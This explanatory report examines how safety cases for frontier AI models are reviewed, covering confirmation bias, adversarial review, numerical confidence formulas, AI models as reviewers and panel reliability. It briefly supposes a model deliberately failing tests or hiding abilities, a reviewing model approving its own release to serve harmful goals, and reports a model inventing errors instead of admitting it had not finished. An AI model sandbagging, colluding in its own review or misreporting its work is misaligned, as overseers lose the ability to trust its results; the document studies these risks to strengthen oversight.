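A reviewer can ask the same question with almost no effort. Suppose the 50 hacking tests had shown that M was dangerous, and the developer had dismissed the result, arguing that the practice networks were unrealistic. A reviewer who would have found that objection convincing should also doubt the actual, reassuring result, since it came from the same networks.

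These experiments support the first half of Leveson's argument, that people interpret evidence to fit a conclusion they favor. They give weaker support to the second half, about reviewers, because the students already held their opinions when they arrived, whereas an outside reviewer may have no opinion about M before opening the safety case. The closest evidence on anchoring is the experiment with the car that would not start, in which even mechanics relied too heavily on the branches they were shown. Leveson's claim that regulators adopt the developer's outlook rests mostly on accident reports and professional judgement.

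The students also had to evaluate studies, not find planted errors. Considering the opposite might make reviewers more even-handed without helping them notice a flaw they would have missed whichever conclusion the study supported. A group with this instruction would be easy to add to the planted-flaw trial described earlier.

### Asking how the system could be unsafe

In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), the software company BlackBerry QNX reports that it wrote six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied outside auditors. For its 2018 certification, it switched to eliminative argumentation, which starts with the hypothesis that the system is unsafe, and this exposed more than 20 problems that the earlier work had missed. Some were trivial, but others took longer to fix, and the company had to submit 13 requests to its certifier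 with plans for dealing with them.

Programmers had to run an automated check on every change to the code and publish the results whenever they sent a change for review. When engineers preparing the earlier cases asked whether this was happening, the programmers said yes, and a random sample supported their answer. In 2018, the engineers asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when it had *not* happened. Some programmers then said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the results were not always published again. This had bothered them for some time, but they had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

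This is the company's own account, and there was no control group. The team had written six cases before and may have improved with practice, or any new method might have led it to re-examine its work. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes, though they had not. The story about the programmers is more convincing than the total, because the same people gave a more useful answer when asked a different question.

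Outside reviewers can use that question too. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. METR could also ask employees to describe the last time one of those assumptions turned out to be wrong.

Diagrams may also contribute to the authors' bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether a safety case's notation influences the structure of its argument. Hobbs later cited the experiment as "some evidence" that the graphical Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias, since an engineer using it has to look for an argument that the system is safe.

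Hawkins would keep the notation but change when people raise objections. In his method, the author writes one level of the argument, looks for challenges to it and deals with them before writing the next. An independent review follows. Hawkins points out that writing the safety case only after the system is finished increases the pressure to show that the system is safe. Early objections take less work to act on, which should make it easier for the author to take them seriously.

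### Adversarial review

Another way to counter bias is to have people with no stake in the case's success attack it. Another contributor to the *NYTimes* discussion wanted every safety case to go through "pitiless non-advocate reviews". The outside review of a missile defense system that Barrett and colleagues cite seems to have been one of these. Leveson reports that the reviewers found so many ways for the system to launch a missile inadvertently that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended, so a search for broken parts would have missed them.

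That result is impressive, but the reviewers used Leveson's own hazard analysis method and also had an outsider's point of view, and either could explain it.

Adversarial review does not remove confirmation bias either. Hobbs says his company puts the bias to good use by asking engineers to argue that the system is unsafe. Those engineers will tend to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of danger, just as the safety case's author read it as a sign of safety. DeepMind's reviewers wrote a counter-case that would apply to almost any AI safety case based mainly on tests, as one would expect from people asked to find objections.

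This bias was useful to the company because engineers could usually settle a doubt by checking a record or asking a colleague. Hobbs reports that they eliminated most of the possible problems they raised. A doubt about whether M is hiding its abilities is much harder to settle, so an AI developer could easily end up with a long list of objections that nobody can confirm or dismiss.

### The cost of rewarding objections

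A reviewer whose reputation depends on finding faults will find them, even in a sound safety case. Suppose a sound case has 30 steps, and an eager reviewer has an independent 5% chance of raising a plausible but mistaken objection to each. The reviewer would object to at least one step in 79% of such cases (1 − 0.95^30). If every objection led to refusal, most of these sound cases would be refused.

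A company's board would also learn very little from the objections. If one case in ten is unsound, and this reviewer objects to 95% of the unsound ones, an objection raises the chance that the case is unsound from 10% to only about 12%.

A second person could decide which objections are correct. If that person dismissed 90% of the mistaken ones, the share of sound cases with at least one remaining objection would fall from 79% to 14%. The second person would need to be independent of the developer, or they might dismiss real flaws too.

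Reviewers' rewards can also reflect how harmful each kind of mistake is. If reviewers earn nine points for a real flaw and lose one for a mistaken objection, they gain on average by reporting any doubt that has more than a 10% chance of being right. This encourages caution without rewarding complaints they know are worthless. However, it only works for objections that can eventually be settled, and reviewers would have an incentive to concentrate on those.

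Even correct objections can mislead people about how safe a system is. Ladkin observes that critics of a long, informal safety argument are almost always right, yet the system often turns out to be acceptably safe. Reviewers are still right to refuse a poorly supported case, but it would be a mistake to tell the public that the system is dangerous, or to make the developer work for months on gaps that barely affect the risk.

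Vague standards make both kinds of error more likely. Ladkin describes a rule in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 for software already used elsewhere. The supplier needs "adequate" documentation of that use, and the new use has to be "sufficiently close" to the old one, but most people do not know what either phrase requires. Assessors come under pressure to accept weak evidence, and suppliers face refusals they do not understand. Ladkin proposes spelling out what counts as adequate. For M, the developer and the reviewer could agree before testing begins on the number of attempts, the networks, the effort required of testers and the success rate that would count against release. A reviewer facing a Friday deadline could then point to a limit the developer had already accepted.

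## Do numerical confidence ratings make reviewers more consistent?

Even if the developer and the reviewer agree in advance on what counts as a pass, the reviewer has to say how convincing the whole argument is. Most reviewers do this in words, which can hide disagreement. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Two reviewers could both write "fairly confident" when one means 70% and the other 95%.

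Some safety engineers therefore ask reviewers to rate each part of an argument and use a formula to combine the ratings. They hope this will show reviewers exactly where they disagree and let anyone reproduce the total. The formula always gives the same total for the same ratings, but two reviewers may rate the same part differently.

### Two scales and a formula

*Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) describes a method in which the reviewer rates every basic fact, assumption and inference on two scales. The decision scale has four levels: acceptable, tolerable, opposable and rejectable. The confidence scale has six, from "for sure" down to "lack of confidence". A typical rating is "with very high confidence acceptable".

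With evenly spaced steps, "for sure" is worth 1 and each step below it is worth 0.2 less. "Acceptable" is worth 1, "tolerable" two-thirds, "opposable" one-third and "rejectable" 0. The reviewer's belief in a statement is then:

belief = confidence × decision

The method converts a rating of "with very high confidence tolerable" into a belief of 0.53 (0.8 × 2/3) and a disbelief of 0.27 (0.8 × 1/3). The remaining 0.2 is uncertainty, so the method separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence.

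If a conclusion needs every one of its premises, the beliefs are multiplied:

belief in conclusion = belief in inference × belief in premise 1 × belief in premise 2 × …

Suppose a reviewer rates M's three sub-claims and the inference above them "with very high confidence acceptable". Multiplying the four ratings gives a belief of 0.8⁴ = 0.41 in the top claim, which is closest to the label "with low confidence acceptable". A second reviewer who chose "for sure acceptable" all four times would get 1. A one-step difference on each rating therefore produces a three-step difference on the top claim.

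Cyra and Górski use a weighted average when each premise supports only part of the conclusion, and another formula when several separate arguments support all of it. The person who writes the argument chooses the formula and the weights, which gives the developer considerable influence over the total.

### Rating the same argument twice

Cyra and Górski tested their method on 31 final-year master's students in information technology, who had attended a two-hour lecture on arguments of this kind. Each student received five short arguments that all fit the same one of three formulas. For each argument, the researchers supplied ten different sets of ratings for the supporting statements, and the student rated the conclusion for each set, making 50 ratings per student. Each student then repeated ten of these ratings, chosen at random.

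The researchers used only 24 of the questionnaires. One student had cheated on the repeat ratings, and others had left out answers or given unreasonable ones, such as confidently accepting a conclusion whose premises they should have confidently rejected.

| Type of argument | Students | Repeat difference: confidence | Repeat difference: decision | Difference from formula: confidence | Difference from formula: decision |
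| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate arguments | 8 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Weighted average | 10 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Every premise necessary | 6 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The differences are measured in steps on the scale and reported as root mean squares, which give large differences more weight. A student would score 1.0 by changing every rating by one step, or by repeating three ratings out of four and changing the fourth by two steps. Someone who picked at random both times would score about 2.4 on the confidence scale and 1.6 on the decision scale. The students were much more consistent than that, but a one-step difference is enough to matter once the formula multiplies the ratings.

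Leaving out the unreasonable answers probably made the students look more consistent than the full group was. The experiment also compared each student only with themselves, and two different reviewers would probably differ more. No group judged the arguments in another way, so the results can't show whether the scales made anyone more consistent.

The last two columns, which Cyra and Górski call "accuracy", measure how closely the students agreed with the formula. Cyra and Górski had also tuned the formula to the same students' answers. Graydon and Holloway (2016) point out in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that the formula might therefore work only on these examples, and that people may generally judge such arguments wrongly.

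The formula came about as close to the students' ratings as their own repeat ratings did. A perfect formula would have come closer, although Cyra and Górski consider this result the best possible. Comparing two ratings by the same student includes the random error of both, while comparing a rating with the formula includes the error of only one. If the errors are independent, a perfect formula would be closer by a factor of √2, or about 0.6 steps instead of 0.90 for confidence when every premise is necessary. Either the formula misses part of how the students reasoned, or they reasoned differently from one another.

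### Twenty claims at 95%

If a safety case needs 20 independent claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a second reviewer who is 98% confident in each claim, it is about 67%. The gap is this large because the first reviewer is consistently harsher. Random differences between reviewers would partly cancel out over 20 ratings.

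If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of 20 claims but doesn't know how the claims depend on each other, the probability that all 20 are true could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, and 20 × 5% = 100%, so if no two claims can be false at once, one of them is always false and the probability is zero. If all the doubts have the same cause, such as M deliberately failing its tests, the claims are either all true or all false, and the probability is 95%.

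Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem in a small section of their cybersecurity case. The section claims that the company would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, and it has seven parts to rate. Multiplying the team's illustrative ratings gave a total of about 20%, and the guaranteed minimum was zero. To reach 95%, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part. The team thinks this would be extremely hard, since one part is a forecast of whether executives would shut down the model despite the cost.

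Multiplication is also wrong for some arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the total depends on the way the claims work together, using three sub-claims with ratings of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | Combined confidence |
| --- | --- |
| All are necessary, dependence unknown (guaranteed minimum) | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before it | 76% |
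| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | 85% |
| They remove overlapping doubts, the smaller sets inside the largest | 90% |
| They remove doubts independently of each other | 99.7% |

The third row also uses ratings for the second and third sub-claims on the assumption that the earlier ones are true (89% and 95%).

Two reviewers who agree on every rating can still disagree about which row applies. A developer has an obvious reason to prefer the last row. For the seven-day shutdown, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the ratings was right after all, so the low total stands, because each stage follows the one before it and the ratings already assumed that the earlier stages had worked.

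### One failed proof among 21 hazards

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published techniques for calculating confidence, including Cyra and Górski's. They made small changes to the inventors' own examples and looked for implausible results. Nine techniques gave such results, and the other three had no suitable example to change.

One technique, by Ayoub and colleagues, scores how sufficient the support for a safety claim is. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument about 21 hazards, which included formal proofs that the developer had eliminated 20 of them. With good evidence throughout, the score was 0.80. When they supposed that one of the proofs was seriously flawed, the score fell only to 0.77, and the argument still counted as acceptable.

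Next, they relabeled 19 of the hazards with good proofs as a single hazard. The system and the evidence were the same, but the score dropped to 0.08 and the argument became unacceptable. Two reviewers who agreed about all the evidence could therefore reach opposite verdicts if they counted the hazards differently.

When Graydon and Holloway tested another technique, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%.

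The inventors had offered little evidence that the techniques work. Apart from Cyra and Górski's experiment, Graydon and Holloway found only a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about one technique. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but nobody had checked the experts' assessments against a known answer.

A number can also give a weak judgement more authority than it deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favor careful use of numbers, acknowledge that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the *Challenger* disaster while engineers had serious concerns about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather.

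### Checking the argument before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, suspect that the techniques fail because they use one calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strongly to believe it. In Assurance 2.0, the reviewer judges soundness first, and a single open defeater stops the process. The flawed proof would have stopped it before anyone calculated a reassuring 0.77. Their newer method also multiplies the total by confidence that the hazard list is complete, so if that confidence were 0.1%, the total could not exceed 0.1%.

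This is a good answer to the problem of strong evidence hiding a serious flaw, but their answer on counting hazards is weaker. They call the example contrived and argue that if a developer splits one set of tests into ten, a reviewer will have less confidence in each part. That is true of tests, but ten separate hazards can each have a complete proof. It would be better to weight each hazard by its share of the risk, which their method allows. Splitting a hazard into ten would then split its weight too, leaving the total unchanged. But the reviewers would have to agree on the weights.

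When reviewers judge soundness before calculating confidence, they can also disagree about soundness. One who thinks the evidence for a sub-claim is just strong enough may go on to calculate 90% confidence in the case, while another who thinks it falls just short will return the case without calculating anything. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby set no general threshold for how strong the evidence must be.

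The recommended formulas have also changed. In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby offered multiplication and the guaranteed minimum as reasonable options, but warned that both give very low totals for large arguments. For example, if 256 items each have 99% confidence, multiplication gives a total below 8%. By December 2025, they no longer recommended either formula for general use, though they still use multiplication for arguments like the seven-day shutdown.

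Bloomfield and Rushby warned in 2022 that confidence ratings may vary greatly between assessors, and they expected a human to make the final decision by judging the whole case. They see the numbers mainly as a way to find weak parts of an argument and compare alternatives. DeepMind's reviewers similarly found the rating exercise more useful than the numbers it produced.

### Asking experts for numbers

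Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts from several European countries how likely a safety function was to fail when needed. They answered four times: after a 20-minute presentation, after individually asking for more information, after seeing the information everyone else had received, and after a group discussion.

Three of the experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The group was about 90% confident that the function would fail in fewer than 1 in 100 uses, the limit for its safety level. But the group's beliefs implied an overall probability of failure of about 1 in 100, right at the limit.

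These two results are compatible because a small chance of being wrong can account for most of the average, as it did for M in the first section. Suppose two reviewers are both 90% sure that the rate is 1 in 1,000. If that is wrong, the first thinks the rate is 1 in 10 and the second thinks it is 1 in 50. The first reviewer's average is then about 1 in 90, which is over the limit, while the second's is about 1 in 345, which is within it.

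A confidence rating is incomplete unless the reviewer also says how bad things could be if they are wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if a reviewer has doubt x that the failure rate is below y, the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as x + y − xy. With 10% doubt and a failure-rate limit of 1 in 100, that is almost 11%.

The exercise was meant to show the shape of experts' beliefs, so it had no comparison group that gave verdicts without numbers. Still, a single group figure would have hidden the three doubters, just as averages in the AI Safety Index can hide disagreement.

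The discussion at the end used the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of each other's estimates and can revise their own. Barrett and colleagues tried a version in which the 50 simulated experts, all copies of one language model, had up to five rounds to agree. Across ten runs of the whole procedure, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

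That is good repeatability, but Graydon and Holloway observe that a technique that always returned "medium confidence" would also be perfectly repeatable. The procedure also gave more weight to the experts whose answers changed least between rounds, so experts could gain weight by being stubborn as well as by being knowledgeable.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 forecasting questions with known answers. By their measure, its probabilities matched the actual frequency of events more closely than those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. But it tended to avoid extreme probabilities, which is a problem if a safety case needs 99.3% confidence in every part. The simulated experts also seemed to disagree more on questions they got wrong, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). If human reviewers follow the same pattern, a board should see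 the spread of their ratings as well as the average.

### Testing whether ratings help

Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether different acceptable arguments for the same system produce similar results. Researchers could run both checks alongside the planted-flaw trial described earlier. Half the reviewers would give each of several short cases a single confidence rating from 0 to 100. The other half would rate every step, and a formula would calculate the total. The researchers would then compare the two groups' intraclass correlations.

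A higher correlation would not be enough to recommend the formula, because multiplication gives longer arguments lower totals. Reviewers could agree closely on the scores while mostly measuring length. To test for this, the researchers could write the same case with 5 hazards and with 20, and plant a serious flaw in half the copies of each. A useful formula would give similar totals to the long and short versions and much lower totals to the flawed ones.

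## Can AI models review safety cases reliably?

Language models can do more in a review than estimate likelihoods, which is what the 50 simulated experts did. A reviewer could ask a model to propose defeaters, score a case against criteria, or check that the cited evidence matches the case's claims. For M, the reviewing model might suggest that the testing tool had crashed, grade the clarity of "serious help", or check the claim that "M failed all 50 tasks" against the transcripts. A model that does one of these tasks well may do another badly.

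The published experiments on safety cases seem to have used only models that are now long outdated. Researchers have tested newer models on planted errors, but those errors were in scientific papers and calculations.

### Proposing defeaters

Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two safety cases, one for the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider and one for a drone's battery. Human analysts had listed 103 defeaters for the first and 20 for the second. For each safety case, the model fully reproduced more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. Across both, it missed 17 of 123 (14%).

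The model did worst on defeaters that challenge an unstated assumption. One collider claim depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and the model missed the analysts' question of whether that was the right signal to monitor. For the drone, it suggested five plausible defeaters that the analysts had overlooked, including attacks by birds, which do happen. Other suggestions were far-fetched, and Gohar and Lutz give no false alarm rate.

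*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, from the same year, reports GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. They averaged 1.40 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), which shows that the model knew the notation. It was not tested on a real case, so there is no hit rate.

In the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) compared the defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini found in one project's report. The models identified similar core risks, and each added others. Neither model found the defeater he considered most important, though they found the general class it belonged to.

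Researchers also need a reliable way to score such lists. Rohlinger and colleagues took machine-written defeaters from an earlier study. Two experts had often disagreed about these defeaters, so the team trained a program on the ones that both had scored alike. The program agreed with the individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other, but that doesn't show that its scores are right.

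### Scoring a case against criteria

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published cases. A fifth case served as a worked example in some prompts. The five covered driving software, an infusion pump and a messaging server. The models scored each case on four criteria from the Goal Structuring Notation standard:

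- **Comprehension:** can a reader trace how the evidence supports the claims?
- **Well-formedness:** is the structure free of errors such as circular arguments?
- **Expressive sufficiency:** is the argument stated fully and unambiguously?
- **Criticism and defeat:** are the premises, taken together, convincing enough to support the conclusion?

With three prompt styles and five runs of each, the models produced 960 reviews. Their average scores were all middling, but they rarely agreed on individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

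Yu and colleagues had no list of the cases' real flaws, so they could not calculate a detection rate. Instead, one co-author rated all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), after agreeing on guidelines with a senior colleague. DeepSeek-R1 did best. With step-by-step instructions and a worked example, its reviews averaged 1.2 for informativeness, 1.9 for coherence (a measure of how much it hallucinated) and 2.7 for usefulness. A review could therefore be detailed and mostly accurate without helping the developer much. Only one person rated the full set, so we don't know how closely a second rater would have agreed.

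The infusion pump case happened to contain some known flaws. It used the same label for different claims several times, and it left one of the two claims labeled G3 without support. The models usually found at least half of the repeated labels but did not reliably find all of them. In one review, Gemini wrongly listed both G3 claims as unsupported.

The models' objections also included missing documents, which the cases mentioned but Yu and colleagues had not provided. A person or a model needs those documents to write a useful review.

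Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to refine the models' reviews. Their results support this for the four models they tested, the newest of which came out in the first half of 2025.

### Checking cited evidence

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the works the case cited on situational awareness supported only a weaker claim than the case made. The outside reviewers had to read the works to discover this. Checking that the works existed would not have been enough, because they were real and on topic.

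*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some were citation errors, which misquoted a cited result or reversed its conclusion. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the citation errors without opening the cited papers, while the team's own system, Skepthical, which has to read them, found 47%. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 found 58% and Skepthical 53%, probably because GPT-5.5 already knew more of that literature. Much of the evidence in an AI safety case is unpublished, so a model reviewing the case would have to open the files.

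Even with access to the files, a model may not open them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers, but according to the logs it never did. Anyone relying on an AI review should therefore ask which files the model opened.

A model can also lose or change a claim's meaning when it translates a safety case into formal logic for a computer to check. Bloomfield had Gemini translate 285 real claims, and 36 of them (13%) lost or changed their meaning. At that rate, a case with 20 claims would have about a 93% chance of containing at least one altered claim, and the computer might then verify a different argument from the one in the original case.

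### How many errors do newer models find?

The best systems in Zubeldia's test found 71% of all errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Medical journal reviewers found about 25–34% of planted errors, but the errors are too different for a fair comparison. Many of the errors in Zubeldia's test were wrong numbers or equations, which a computer can check quickly.

Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked only for a referee report. With detailed instructions and the same model and tools, it found 61%. A developer who says an AI reviewed its safety case should therefore also publish the prompt.

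On clean papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' objections were clearly wrong. This figure can't be used to calculate d′, which requires the share of sound passages that drew an objection. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

AI reviewers still have trouble noticing omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that it was missing. GPT-5.5 made about 50 comments per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

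The most recent models did very well on a narrower task. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested models on medical physics calculations. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, found at least 96.7% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. That implies a d′ of at least 3.6, compared with 0.84 for the two imaginary reviewers described earlier. However, most of the planted errors were large, and half of the calculations contained one. If only one calculation in 100 were wrong, a model with those rates would raise about four false alarms for every real error it found.

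Models may also review less reliably when they are given more text. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro caught 50% of planted errors when it read one document at a time, but 2.8% in large batches. It did not report that it had not finished, and instead invented errors, such as a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents. Newer models may do better, but Yu and colleagues mention that an air traffic control safety case can run to over 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Tests on short papers are weak evidence of how well a model would review a case of that size.

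### Which objections depend on the model's ability?

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works and concluded that nobody had demonstrated that language models were fit for these uses. Only eight described a test of the models' performance. Some tested the models' knowledge of notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others asked the models to reproduce published arguments or defeaters, which might have been in their training data. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases.

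Graydon and Lehman expected models to struggle with unusual cases and to repeat familiar patterns whether or not they apply. The 2026 results weaken this objection, though they don't come from safety cases. Graydon and Lehman's concern about training data has become stronger, because newer models were probably trained on more of the published examples.

Other objections would apply even to an excellent model. Supervising a model's output is a different task from writing or reviewing an argument, and Graydon and Lehman point out that nobody knows how well people do it. A model should have to outperform the alternatives, such as giving people a checklist of common defeaters. They also think the savings may be small, because thinking is the hard part of a safety case and automation can't remove it.

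Bloomfield raised a related problem by asking why he had preferred the "worse" safety report. His argument suggests he valued the understanding behind a report more than its polish. People who struggle to write a safety case learn how the system works and where it might fail, and Britain's nuclear safety principles treat the case as a way to show that understanding. If a model writes a polished report in an afternoon, the report no longer shows that anyone at the company understands the system, and a better model would make this problem worse.

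*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the decision-maker, who would have to explain the case, reason from it, predict what would happen in new situations, and challenge and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For M, a board member might have to predict what would happen if the monitoring failed for a day. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for an imaginary robotics company, but nobody has taken them yet.

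### When the drafter and the reviewer are both models

If the same model drafts and reviews a case, it is likely to miss threats in the review that it missed in the draft. Using another company's model for the review should help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Bloomfield gives this overlap as a reason not to treat the ChatGPT and Gemini lists as independent.

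In Litvak's results, all 11 systems missed the same seven errors out of 100. If they had missed errors independently, at the rates in the published ranking, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. This overlap shows that agreement among many models is much weaker evidence than it would be if their misses were independent. It doesn't prove that the models share a blind spot, because some errors may be hard for any reader.

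A reviewing model may also have a stake in the outcome. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a review by Claude of an assessment that covered Claude models. Suppose a model reviews the safety case for its own release. It will approve a sound case if it has no harmful goals, but it will also approve if it has harmful goals and release would serve them. Its approval is therefore almost no evidence about whether it has such goals. Its objections are more useful because a person can check them.

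The developer has a stake too, and it usually writes the prompt. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that stricter prompts led a model to miss fewer errors in proofs but raise more false alarms. A developer could therefore get an easier review by writing a lenient prompt, without changing the model. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the prompt before seeing the case.

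Even an honest model can persuade people of things that aren't true. An engineer might need a week to check a plausible, well-written objection about M's test networks. A well-written explanation of why there is no problem is more dangerous, because a busy reviewer may not check it at all.

Reviewers may also defer to the model. Bloomfield found that looking for defeaters with a model could "displace actual thinking effort" and was "somewhat addictive". Reviewers who write down their own doubts before reading the model's list at least have something to compare it with.

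### Testing people and models together

The planted-flaw trial described earlier could settle much of this if researchers gave some cases to people alone, some to models alone, and some to people working with a model. They would measure detection and false alarm rates for all three groups, and count omissions separately.

A person and a model together would not necessarily do better than the model alone. Suppose people find 30% of the flaws and a model finds 70%. If they search separately, their misses are independent, and the review keeps everything either of them finds, together they will find 79%. But if the person only checks the model's list and wrongly dismisses a quarter of the real flaws on it, the pair will find about 53%, less than the model's 70%. The person might still be useful if they also removed most of the false alarms. Half of the people working with a model should therefore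 write their own list first, and the other half should start from the model's.

The trial should also compare reviews by the model that drafted a case with reviews by a model from another company. Researchers would have to keep the cases unpublished so that later models couldn't learn the answers. They could then rerun the model-only part with each new model and compare its results with the original human results.

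## How much more reliable is a panel, and what is its approval worth?

Experts who review the same argument separately often find different flaws and give it different scores. Combining the judgements of several reviewers makes the scores more consistent, and a simple formula gives the size of the improvement. Accuracy improves less, because reviewers who share a blind spot will miss the same flaw no matter how many of them there are.

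### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

After 9/11 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, US intelligence agencies adopted written standards for good reasoning, with a detailed guide for scoring reports against them. An experiment at the University of Melbourne tested how consistently people apply the guide. Fifteen people with experience marking essays practiced together for two hours, until they seemed to agree on what the criteria meant, and then scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems.

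They still differed a good deal. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.37, so only 37% of the variance in scores came from real differences between the reports. Averaging several raters' scores helped:

| Raters averaged | Intraclass correlation | Usual label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

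The researchers advised using at least three raters. A safety case may need more, because these reports were short and self-contained, and the researchers expected real problems to be harder to judge.

Removing one criterion improved reliability almost as much as adding raters. The raters agreed very little on one of the eight criteria, the use of visual information. Without it, three raters reached a reliability of 0.76, about the same as six raters using the full guide.

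Some raters doubted that the guide measured good reasoning at all. One complained that a report scored very well because its message was clear, even though it didn't answer the assigned question. A panel of 15 might agree almost perfectly about such a report and still misjudge its reasoning.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

If one reviewer's scores have reliability r, the average of k reviewers' scores has reliability:

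kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose r is 0.3. Out of every 100 units of variance, 30 come from real differences between the cases and 70 from the reviewers' individual errors. Averaging three reviewers leaves the 30 units unchanged but cuts the 70 to about 23, because independent errors partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is 30 / (30 + 23), or about 0.56. With six reviewers, it is 0.72.

Each extra reviewer adds less reliability than the one before. Going from one reviewer to three raises reliability by 0.26, but going from six to ten raises it by only 0.09, and reaching 0.90 takes 21 reviewers.

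A starting value of 0.3 is realistic for expert review. *Can We Evaluate the Quality of Software Engineering Experiments?* (Kitchenham, Sjøberg et al., 2010) cites a survey of 16 studies of scientific peer review in which agreement generally fell between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Errors that survive averaging

The formula predicts how closely one panel's average would match the average of another panel of similar people. It treats anything the reviewers have in common, including shared mistakes, as a real difference between the cases.

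Suppose only 20 of the 30 consistent units reflect how strong the arguments are, and the other 10 reflect how well the cases are written, because every reviewer is too easily impressed by good prose. Averaging six reviewers' scores reduces the individual errors from 70 units to about 12. Strength of argument then accounts for 48% of the variance in the average, up from 20% for one reviewer, so the panel is more accurate. But the share that comes from good prose also rises, from 10% to 24%, and it would reach a third with an unlimited number of reviewers.

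Averaging can also hide a serious flaw that only one person noticed. If five reviewers give the case for M a score of 80, and the sixth discovers that the testing tool crashed and gives it 20, the average is 70 and the median is 80. A panel can therefore average its scores, but it should keep every objection until someone has checked it. Under Assurance 2.0, the sixth reviewer's defeater would block the top claim whatever the other five thought.

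### Does discussion help?

The eight experienced software researchers on Kitchenham's team wanted to grade published experiments. They expected little difficulty judging quality objectively, and reported that they were wrong. Each scored four papers on nine questions, so a paper's total could be from 9 to 36. Their totals for the first paper ranged from 12 to 21.

They then reread the papers, revised their own scores, and met in pairs to agree on joint scores. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest totals for each way of combining reviewers:

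| Method | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Two reviewers averaged, no discussion | 8.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Median of four reviewers, no discussion | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| One pair after discussion | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Two pairs averaged after discussion | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Averaging the results of two pairs gave the smallest gap, or tied for the smallest, on every paper. Kitchenham and colleagues concluded that four people who discussed the papers in pairs were more reliable than eight who worked alone.

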